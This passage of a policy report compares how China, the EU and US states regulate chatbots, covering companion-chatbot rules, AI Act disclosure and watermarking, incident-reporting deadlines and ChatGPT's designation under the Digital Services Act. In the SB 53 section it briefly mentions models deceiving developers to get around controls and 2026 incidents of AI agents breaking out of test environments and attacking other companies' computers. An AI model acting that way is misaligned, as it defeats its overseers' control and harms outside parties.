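The four-hour deadline is much shorter than the GDPR's 72 hours, but it applies only to very large incidents, with a threshold a thousand times higher than Korea's. A leak the size of ChatGPT's in March 2023 would probably fall far below that threshold. Such a leak would still fall under the PIPL, which requires a company to notify the authorities and the people affected immediately and sets no minimum number. The company may skip the notice to individuals if it has effectively prevented any harm, unless the authorities order otherwise.

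### Chatbots that act as companions

On 27 December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for chatbots that offer emotional companionship. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes heated discussion of the draft among people who work on AI in China. The CAC and four other bodies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July.

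The draft rules covered services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with people. The final rules apply only if the emotional interaction is sustained (Jiang, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, 2026). This excludes ordinary customer service, according to Latham & Watkins' *China introduces rules for AI companion* (2026). It is less clear whether the rules cover a general chatbot that some users turn to every night for comfort.

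Providers must assess the safety of their services, take measures against addiction, and protect minors and elderly users. For minors, Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports a ban on content that could encourage unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme emotions or promote harmful habits. Providers also may not give users' interaction data to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). Unless an exception applies, this would rule out a sale like the one Character.AI proposed in its bankruptcy.

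In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) welcome the rules but find them imprecise. They want a clearer definition of the service and separate duties for companies that deal with users directly and those that only supply the technology. They also find the standard for identifying vulnerable users too narrow and propose taking mental state into account. A lonely, depressed 35-year-old may need more protection than a cheerful pensioner. But a provider can recognise the depression only by analysing intimate conversations, and Article 11 of the Interim Measures requires it to keep such data to a minimum.

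## The European Union's AI Act and its duties for chatbots

The European Union took more than three years to turn its draft AI Act into final law, compared with three months for China's rules on generative AI. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published the draft in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, banning a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and setting strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Most of the draft did not apply to a chatbot that can write both poems and tax letters, because such a chatbot has no single intended purpose. The draft did require the chatbot's provider to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine, and anyone who used it to make a deepfake to disclose that.

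### From the 2021 draft to the final Act

Chatbots were the main subject of debate by 14 June 2023, when the European Parliament voted on its version of the AI Act. Parliament added duties for "foundation models", the large models behind chatbots, and three more for models that generate content. France, Germany and Italy resisted these duties. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on binding rules for these models, now called general-purpose AI models, but kept the heaviest duties for the most capable ones.

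| Parliament's extra duties for generative models, June 2023 | Final Act, in force since 1 August 2024 |
|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | Kept, and extended to marking generated content so that software can detect it (Article 50) |
| Build in safeguards against illegal output | Dropped as a general duty |
| Publish a summary of copyrighted training data | Widened to all training content (Article 53) |

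Parliament designed the summary for authors and publishers, but the final version also covers text whose copyright nobody would go to court to defend, including much of what people post about each other.

The duty to prevent illegal output returned in 2026 in a much narrower form. Around the turn of the year, users had used xAI's chatbot Grok to undress real women in photographs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended to make such material. A provider also breaks it if a system lacks adequate safeguards and people can repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes. A chatbot with an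 image generator therefore needs filters, and its provider has to respond when users report a way around them.

The ban does not cover invented accusations in text. The Norwegian whom ChatGPT called a murderer gained nothing from it.

### Disclosure and marking

The duties in Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published 13 days earlier, explain how the Commission interprets these duties, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

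Providers must design a chatbot so that people learn, at the latest during their first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. Providers can choose the form of the notice, but children must be able to understand it if they are likely to use the service. No notice is necessary if it would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person that they are dealing with AI. The law firm William Fry says the guidelines interpret this exception narrowly.

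The notice adds little for someone who deliberately opens ChatGPT. It is more useful on a telephone helpline, or when people deal with an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. If Anna Keller's landlord uses an agent to answer tenants' emails, the agent should tell her that it is an AI acting for the landlord, according to the guidelines. A provider that cannot predict when its agent will deal with people should instruct it to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely.

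Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can read. One technique is a watermark hidden in the content. In a common design for text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at every step, and the model favours one half too slightly for readers to notice. A detector that has the key counts the favoured words. Ordinary text would contain about 100 of them in every 200 words, so a 200-word passage with 130 is almost certainly generated.

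Such a watermark weakens if someone rewrites the text, and a short answer contains too few words for a reliable count. A voluntary code of practice therefore generally calls for several layers of marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). A provider might combine a watermark with a label in the file's metadata. Google is working with OpenAI and other companies on its SynthID watermark, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026). Shared tools would help, because a detector that recognises only one company's content is of limited use to someone who does not know where a picture came from.

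Marking is not required when AI only helps with standard editing, such as correcting spelling, or does not substantially change what the user supplied.

Companies and other professional users must also label deepfakes visibly. They must label generated text too if it informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. If a newspaper published the fake flood video from the Chinese example, it would have to label it. A private person who posted it for fun would not, although the provider of the video generator would still have to mark the file. The AI Act would not require the social network to look for that mark. The Commission only encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people detect generated content, whereas Chinese platforms must check for marks. This is a serious gap, since viewers cannot see a machine-readable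 mark unless software reads it.

### Documentation and the summary of training data

Articles 53 and 55 concern the model rather than the chatbot, and have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. They must also explain each model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it, and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Free open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they are among the most capable.

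The provider must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. The AI Office issued a template for this summary in July 2025. Under the template, the provider must list the top 10% of web domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from them. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The provider must also name the large public datasets it used and state whether it trained on users' chats.

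If a friend wrote about Anna's multiple sclerosis on a big health forum, Anna might find the forum on the list, but the list would not show whether the provider had used the post. A small forum might not be listed at all. Still, a provider that completes the template discloses far more than OpenAI did in the Canadian case, where it described its sources in a single sentence in a help article. Anna would at least know which companies to ask about her data.

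A separate code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets out how to comply with Articles 53 and 55. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the first signatories and that Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign the code must still comply with the Act and demonstrate their compliance in another way.

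### Serious incidents

Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text. For a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

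Providers of these models must test them, including by simulating attacks, reduce the systemic risks they find, and protect the models against theft. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

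- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights

Article 73 contains a similar duty for high-risk systems. For example, a software company that uses OpenAI's model to build a tool that ranks job applicants is the provider of a high-risk system. It has to report the tool's serious incidents, normally to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. OpenAI would report under Article 55 if its model was involved in causing them. Article 73 sets its own deadlines, while those for Article 55 come from the code for general-purpose models.

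| What happened | Most capable models (Article 55 and the code) | High-risk systems (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |

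These are the deadlines for a first report, which may be incomplete. Under the code, the provider then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

Dangerous medical advice, which Article 33 of the GDPR leaves out, is therefore reportable if it leads to serious harm. It is less clear whether invented accusations are reportable. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and the GDPR requires accuracy, so the last item on the list, if read literally, could include any false statement about a person. A provider with hundreds of millions of users would then have to file reports constantly. The AI Office will probably expect something more serious or systematic, and a single false accusation of murder may not be enough.

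Neither article requires the provider to tell the victims, whereas Article 34 of the GDPR does when a leak puts them at high risk. Both apply only after the harm has occurred. If the attacker in Tumbler Ridge had lived in the EU, OpenAI might have had to report its model's role after the deaths, but neither article would have required it to alert the police when it banned the account.

### Dates, fines and the new supervisor

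The amending regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules were due to apply.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55, for new models |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50; the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models |
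| 2 December 2026 | Marking by generators already on the market before 2 August 2026; the ban on sexual images described above |
| 2 August 2027 | Articles 53 and 55, for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The four-month transition covered only machine-readable marking, so ChatGPT's provider had to meet the disclosure duty from August. The reporting duty in Article 73 has hardly anything to apply to before December 2027, when the rules that define high-risk systems start. Until then, the developer of a hiring tool that systematically rejects women does not have to report the problem under the AI Act, although discrimination law already applies.

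Large companies that break Article 50 or the duties for models face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the prohibited uses, including the sexual images, the maximum is €35 million or 7%. Giving authorities incorrect information carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. The GDPR's maximum for serious violations is €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher. Three percent of the revenue figure that Italy's authority used in 2024 would have been about €28 million, nearly twice the fine that the court in Rome annulled.

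The amendment also made the AI Office the supervisor of ChatGPT under the AI Act. The Office has sole authority when one company or group provides both the model and the system built on it, except in some areas such as law enforcement. A company therefore cannot escape an investigation by opening an office in another member state, as OpenAI in effect did in the Italian GDPR case. The AI Office can order access to a provider's systems, which OpenAI refused in Canada, and can enter the provider's premises in the EU. It can also make a company's commitments binding, a power Canada's federal commissioner lacked when he accepted OpenAI's commitments.

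### What providers have disclosed so far

Some developers have used the template for training data, including Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models, which published a summary for SmolLM3, one of its small models. This shows that a company can complete the form, but the case was easy because Hugging Face had already made most of the data public. A company being sued by authors over its training text has more reason to be vague.

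The best-known independent measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers from Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 indicators, covering subjects such as where the training data came from and how people use the model. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025, four months after Article 53 took effect. In the December 2025 index, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

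The fall does not prove that companies became more secretive, because the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies with low scores. But training data, which the public summary must describe, was among the subjects companies were most opaque about. The Act's timetable may partly explain this, since the AI Office could not yet fine anyone and models released before August 2025 had two more years to comply.

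More companies have committed to the code on marking. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories by 18 November, 103 of them for the section on providers' duties. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Meta, which had rejected the code for general-purpose models. xAI and Midjourney are not on the list. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, enforcement will focus on whether signatories keep to the code. Signing requires little of a company until somebody checks compliance, so the list is better evidence of companies' intentions than of how much content they mark.

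### Beside the GDPR

Article 2(7) of the AI Act, which the 2026 amendment reworded, leaves the GDPR in place. A provider that publishes a perfect summary of its training data still needs a legal basis for the scraping. It must also tell people about their rights, as Article 14 of the GDPR requires, and the AI Office's template for the summary does not cover this. The AI Act gives people no right to have personal data, such as a diagnosis, deleted.

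The new Article 4a makes a narrow exception that lets providers, including those of chatbots, use sensitive data to find and correct bias when other data would not do. A provider could use health records to test whether its model gives worse answers to people who mention an illness, but it must protect the records, keep them from outsiders and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The exception does not allow it to train on someone's diagnosis for general purposes.

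Some events fall under both the AI Act and the GDPR. Suppose hackers steal a model that has memorised personal data. If the theft puts the people whose data it contains at risk, the provider has 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority under the GDPR. Under the code for general-purpose models, it has five days to notify the AI Office. The data-protection authority will ask whose data an outsider could extract, while the AI Office will ask what someone could do with a copy of the model without safeguards.

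The ChatGPT leak of March 2023 would probably still fall under only the GDPR if it happened today, because the fault was in a cache, not the model, and nobody is known to have suffered serious harm. But if a chatbot persuades a diabetic to stop taking insulin, only the AI Act is likely to require a report.

Cooperation between the authorities could be difficult. If AI Office inspectors find evidence of unlawful scraping, they can use it only for the purposes of the AI Act. Ireland's data-protection authority can probably request documents under Article 77, which gives authorities that protect fundamental rights access to them, but it would have to know what to ask for.

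### The proposal to change the GDPR

The July 2026 amendment was one part of the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. Another part would change the GDPR. Parliament was still working on that part in May 2026, when negotiators agreed on the AI part, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The EU does not appear to have adopted the GDPR changes since.

The Commission wants the GDPR to state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The usual test of necessity and balance would still apply, and anyone could object to the use of their personal data without giving a reason. The EDPB had already accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that legitimate interests can justify training, so the change would mainly give providers more legal certainty.

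The proposal on sensitive data would change more, because it would relax the rule that a single sensitive item can bring a whole scraped dataset under the GDPR's prohibition. A company would have to try to keep such data out and remove any it finds. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the company could leave the data in the model but would have to keep it out of the answers. This would largely decide the dispute over retraining that Juliussen and CNIL have left open, probably against Anna, because the provider could filter out her diagnosis instead of retraining the model.

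Supporters argue that providers cannot comply with the present law, because none can check trillions of words for every mention of an illness. They say a realistic rule that authorities enforce would protect people better than one that every provider of a large model breaks. A case-by-case test, they add, is harder for small European developers to manage than for OpenAI, because they cannot afford its lawyers.

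Critics, including Max Schrems's organisation noyb, answer that the proposal rewards companies for scraping first. A hospital that kept health data without a legal ground could not argue that deleting it was too much work, and it is hard to see why an AI company should be able to. The right to object also does little for people like Anna, as with the opt-out Altman proposed to the Senate, so the criticism is more persuasive for scraped text than for account holders' chats.

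The Commission also proposes a single EU portal for reporting leaks, in addition to the 96-hour deadline and the high-risk threshold. With such a portal, OpenAI would have avoided its 2023 mistake of telling the Irish authority about the leak but not the Italian one. Under the higher threshold, however, OpenAI might not have had to report that leak at all.

In February 2026, the EDPB and the EU's data-protection supervisor supported the changes on leaks but strongly objected to a narrower definition of personal data in the same proposal. Their support is understandable, given how many trivial reports they receive. But companies would then have to tell authorities about a leak only when it was serious enough that they also had to warn the people affected, so authorities could miss a series of smaller leaks that points to a careless provider.

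### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which brought it under the strictest part of a third law, the Digital Services Act. The category covers services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and PPC Land (2026) reports 159.1 million for ChatGPT. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

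The Digital Services Act was written for companies that carry other people's content, such as social networks and search engines. ChatGPT fits this category best when it searches the web and links to what it finds. It fits less well when the model answers from its parameters alone, even though many of the invented accusations arose that way. Search Engine Journal notes that the Commission designated ChatGPT itself. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the open questions to be answered only as the Commission supervises the service.

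OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, which means by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). It must assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT creates, including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, users' mental and physical health, elections and fundamental rights. Because the list includes illegal content, part of what Parliament wanted in 2023 now applies to ChatGPT through a different law. Since the fundamental rights include data protection, OpenAI can hardly leave false statements about private people out of its assessment.

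An independent auditor must examine OpenAI's compliance every year, and approved researchers can request access to its data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the maximum for breaking Article 50 of the AI Act. Lena-Maria Boswald of the German think tank Interface told the news agency AFP that OpenAI already had to manage risks under the AI Act, but the new duties could widen the scope.

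The AI Act and the Digital Services Act overlap, and the legislators tried to limit the duplication. For a service like ChatGPT, the Commission is to start its examination of the AI system from the risk assessment and audit under the Digital Services Act. But according to the recitals of the amending regulation, the authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

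A designated service publishes its risk assessment together with the audit, up to three months after receiving the auditor's report. If OpenAI uses all the time the law allows, its first assessment of ChatGPT will appear around spring 2028.

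## The United States: the Senate framework of 2023 and the state laws that followed

On 8 September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework that would require companies developing models like GPT-4 to obtain a licence. Their proposal was stricter than the AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating. Sam Altman had asked their subcommittee for a licensing agency four months earlier. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy (2023). Congress did not enact the framework, and most American rules written specifically for chatbots now come from the states.

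### A licence for GPT-4

AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), about a page long, proposes that companies register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risks, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting adverse incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share enforcement.

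The senators deferred decisions about which tests a model would have to pass, whether data governance would restrict scraping, and how quickly a company would have to report an incident.

Developers would also have to give users, and companies building on their models, the essential facts about the models' training data, accuracy, limits and safety. Users would have a right to know when they were dealing with AI. The oversight body would run a public database of models that also recorded significant incidents and failures that caused harm. The database would have gone further than the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to report serious incidents to authorities but does not guarantee that the public will hear of them.

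The framework's only sentence on personal data promises consumers control over how AI systems use it. "Control" could mean consent before training, an opt-out or a right to deletion. Only consent before training would protect people who don't know their data is being scraped.

The framework would let people sue when a model breached their privacy, violated their civil rights or caused other harm that courts recognise. The senators also wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not apply to AI. If ChatGPT called an American a murderer, as it did the Norwegian, that person would then not have to argue about whether the accusation counted as someone else's words.

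CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, was sympathetic. Its director had told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need an agency to license AI software. But the centre said the government must first define which harms a licensed company has to prevent, and suggested starting from the centre's own work on the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of cases in which AI has caused harm.

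The lack of that definition is also one of the best arguments against licensing. An aviation regulator can certify an aircraft because engineers agree on what airworthiness means and how to test for it. In 2023 nobody had an equivalent test for a model that writes poems, code and medical advice. Without such a test, an agency would either approve nearly every model or decide by instinct.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that summer that licensing would be neither feasible nor effective. Training gets cheaper every year, so the agency would have to police more and more developers. If it succeeded, a few approved companies would supply everybody, and one flaw in a popular model would turn up in thousands of products. Zhang's worry that large companies would capture their regulator is another objection to licensing, although Blumenthal and Hawley did propose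 strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff. Their example of a model that would need a licence, GPT-4, is also out of date. Within two years anyone could download better models, so a licence requirement set at that level would now cover many small developers.

China has approved over a thousand services through its licence-like filing system, so licensing does not have to limit the market to a few companies. But Chinese officials also use that system for political censorship, and American courts are especially suspicious of any rule that requires the government's permission before publication. An American licensing body would have had to avoid any control over what chatbots say about politics.

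### Promises and a bill on training data

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had already made voluntary commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023. Besides testing and public reporting, they promised to protect their models against theft, give outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities, and develop watermarks or similar marks for generated audio and images. They did not promise to disclose their training data or to report incidents to an authority, and they treated privacy mainly as a subject for research. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best then available. The testing promise therefore did not cover GPT-4, which the senators used as their example of a model that needed a licence.

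In December 2023 Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer introduced a much narrower bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. It would have required the FTC to set standards for what developers publish about their training data, including its sources and whether they keep what users type. It would not have required licences or a new agency. Its requirements were close to those the EU was about to adopt, so large providers would have had to do much of the work anyway. Congress did not pass this bill either.

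### What California and New York enacted

State legislatures took up several of the framework's ideas in separate laws, but left out the licence.

| Law | Who must comply | In force | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 (training data) | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians, whatever their size | 1 January 2026 | None of its own |
| California SB 942 (content disclosure) | Makers of image, audio or video generators with over 1 million monthly users | 2 August 2026 | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
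| California SB 243 (companion chatbots) | Operators of companion chatbots, whatever their size | 1 January 2026 | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more |
| California SB 53 (frontier safety) | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation, for developers above that revenue |
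| New York RAISE Act (frontier safety) | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected the data, and whether any of it is copyrighted, licensed or synthetic. The duty applies to systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022, which includes ChatGPT. Unlike the EU's template, the law does not require a list of the most heavily scraped websites, so Anna could read a complete summary without learning whether the forum where her friend posted was among the sources.

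The summary must also state whether the data includes personal information. The law takes its definition of personal information from California's privacy statute, which excludes much of what is publicly available. A developer could therefore scrape millions of names from public pages and argue that few of them are personal information under the law.

AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, so officials would probably have to enforce it through California's general law against unfair business practices. xAI sued the state over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the requirement to publish summaries of training data would give away trade secrets and force the company to speak.

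SB 942 requires providers to put a hidden mark in the images, audio and video their systems make. The mark contains the provider's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique number. Providers must also give users the option of a visible label and offer a free tool that detects the provider's own marks. Someone who receives a suspicious video can upload it to one of these tools, but may have to guess which provider's tool to use.

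California postponed SB 942 from January to August 2026, the month in which Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect. From January 2027, large online platforms will have to look for marks identifying AI-generated content and tell users about them, as Chinese platforms already must. SB 942 doesn't cover text, so a chatbot's invented accusation or an AI-generated fake news article needs no mark.

**Companion chatbots.** SB 243 followed lawsuits by parents who blamed Character.AI and OpenAI for their children's suicides. It covers chatbots that give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations, but not ordinary customer service bots. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is AI. The operator may not run the chatbot without a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol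 must include referring users at risk to crisis services.

Stricter rules apply when the operator knows that a user is a minor. At least every three hours, the chatbot must by default remind the user that it is not human and suggest a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures against sexual images and sexual encouragement. These duties don't cover a 15-year-old who gave a false age that the operator believed. Because they depend on what the operator knows, a company that checks ages carefully takes on more obligations than one that doesn't.

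From 1 July 2027, operators must also report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services, without identifying anyone. These figures could show whether a problem is growing, but they arrive too late to help in an individual case.

### Fifteen days, 24 hours or 72 hours

SB 53 comes closest to the incident reporting that Blumenthal and Hawley wanted. Its threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's, so some models subject to the AI Act's strictest duties fall outside California's law.

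Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model.

In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority that can respond, such as the police. New York's deadline is 72 hours from when the company determines that an incident occurred, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's office. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, SB 315, which also sets a 72-hour deadline and adds compulsory independent audits. *Frontier AI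 Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies privacy law, compares the three laws and finds their main duties very similar.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California counts the theft of a model, or a loss of control over it, only if it results in death or injury. It also counts harm caused when a catastrophic risk materializes, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

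If thieves copied a model and nobody had yet been harmed, the EU's code for general-purpose models would give the developer five days to tell the AI Office, but California might not require a report. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked other companies' computers could also fall outside California's definition of a reportable incident, since a cyberattack can do great damage without injuring anyone.

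Most of the events in the earlier cases fall even further outside these laws. Neither the ChatGPT leak of March 2023 nor the invented murder involved a catastrophic risk. The 24-hour rule would probably not have applied to OpenAI's decision not to call the police before the Tumbler Ridge attack, because that decision concerned a dangerous user rather than a dangerous failure of the model.

Californians also learn less than they would have under the Senate framework. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027, so outsiders can't check how many incidents a particular company has had. A reasonable argument for this secrecy is that a report explaining how someone stole a model could help the next thief.

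Companies accepted these laws partly because they already did much of what the laws require. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that match industry practice became law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's more demanding SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and Hochul negotiated the fines down to their present amounts.

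Writing industry practice into law still has some value, because a company that could once drop a voluntary framework when a competitor got ahead now risks a fine for doing so. But the fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, and the 15-day reporting deadline is generous compared with the three days the EU allows for reporting a data breach.

### From training data to teenagers

The 2023 framework dealt with children in a single clause, a call for "strict limits" on generative AI involving them. By 2026, children were the main subject of many proposals. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 bills specifically about chatbots in 37 states that year.

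The tracker sorts the bills that have passed at least one chamber by 19 kinds of duty. Some would have been familiar to Blumenthal and Hawley, such as telling users that they are talking to AI, assessing risks and submitting to audits. Many others concern age and emotion:

- checking users' ages, getting parents' consent, or barring minors altogether
- keeping certain content away from minors
- limiting chatbots that imitate people or simulate feelings
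- detecting users in crisis and responding to them
- restricting designs meant to keep people chatting

Michigan's SB 760, which has passed one chamber, shows how far the emphasis has moved. The tracker lists it as covering age checks, content for minors, human-like behaviour, harm to others and engagement, but none of the five duties on disclosure and transparency. The bill would also limit training and the collection or sharing of data, according to the tracker. The attorney general could enforce it, and private citizens could sue under it.

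Congress has moved in the same direction. The Future of Privacy Forum lists five major federal chatbot bills, including the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, two years after they proposed licensing the underlying models.

Parents who have lost a child move legislators more than a list of scraped websites does. The remedies are also easier to write, because a legislature can require a reminder every three hours without first deciding what a neural network stores. But the new emphasis leaves adults in despair with fewer protections than teenagers, and hardly any of these duties help people who never use a chatbot but appear in its training data.

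Age checks can also conflict with data protection. To find out who is 15, a company has to ask everyone for a document or a selfie, or analyse how they write. Bills that require age checks but also limit data collection, as Michigan's does, at least address the problem.

Many of these bills will fail. In 2025 the states enacted 131 of 1,134 AI bills, or about 12%, by an industry group's count. If the 126 chatbot bills passed at the same rate in 2026, about 15 would become law.

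### Beside the state privacy statutes

About 20 states have general privacy laws, and the newer AI laws leave them in place. A company that complies with AB 2013 may still have to answer Californians' requests under the California Consumer Privacy Act. The act, which covers companies above a certain size, lets people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale, but it generally does not require companies to show a legal basis before collecting data.

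For users' chats, the two kinds of law complement each other fairly well. A Californian can ask OpenAI to delete what she typed, and SB 243 governs a companion chatbot's replies. A California amendment in force since January 2025 also specifies that personal information can exist inside an AI system that is able to output it. This settles in principle a question that European authorities left to the facts of each case.

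The privacy act does much less for people whose information appears in scraped text. Suppose Anna Keller lives in Los Angeles. Her right to deletion covers only data that the company collected *from her*, and her diagnosis came from a friend's post. The act also excludes publicly available information, which includes anything a person told someone who then made it public, unless the person had restricted it to a specific audience. Anna would have to argue that telling one friend in confidence was such a restriction. That is a decent argument, but she would not need it under the GDPR.

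Separate laws in every state require companies to tell residents about certain data breaches, and since January 2026 California has given companies 30 days to do so. California's law covers medical information and full card numbers together with a security code, but not a name with the last four digits of a card. A repeat of the ChatGPT leak might therefore not require notice to subscribers, though it could if chat titles about an illness appeared next to a user's name.

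The RAISE Act will require OpenAI to report a catastrophic failure to New York State within 72 hours. The state had no general privacy law when it passed the act, so New Yorkers have no general right to see what information the company holds about them.

### The first attempts to override the states

Whether federal law should override state law, known as preemption, became the main dispute about AI legislation in Washington. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium's supporters had first proposed ten years and then offered five.

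President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act could be void where it conflicts with federal rules.

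Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the argument of Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The centre told the FTC that the agency has no such authority either. Butler is clearly right about the executive order, because instructions to federal officials do not repeal state laws. But pressure can still lead states to change their laws without a court ruling. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based mainly on notices, before any judge had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. The suits were probably not the only reason, since Colorado politicians already had doubts about the original act and had postponed it.

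### The drafts of 2026

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first serious bipartisan bill, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have made much of SB 53 national law, including its deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours, and required large developers to hire licensed private auditors. In return, it would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models.

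According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the draft would have overridden California's AB 2013, which requires public summaries of the data used to train models. The sponsors wanted to spare small and open-source developers the paperwork. The draft would also have replaced part of SB 942 with voluntary federal standards for marking content. It preserved laws on civil rights, copyright and consumer privacy, so Californians would have kept their right to delete chats. It also preserved rules on how companies offer AI products.

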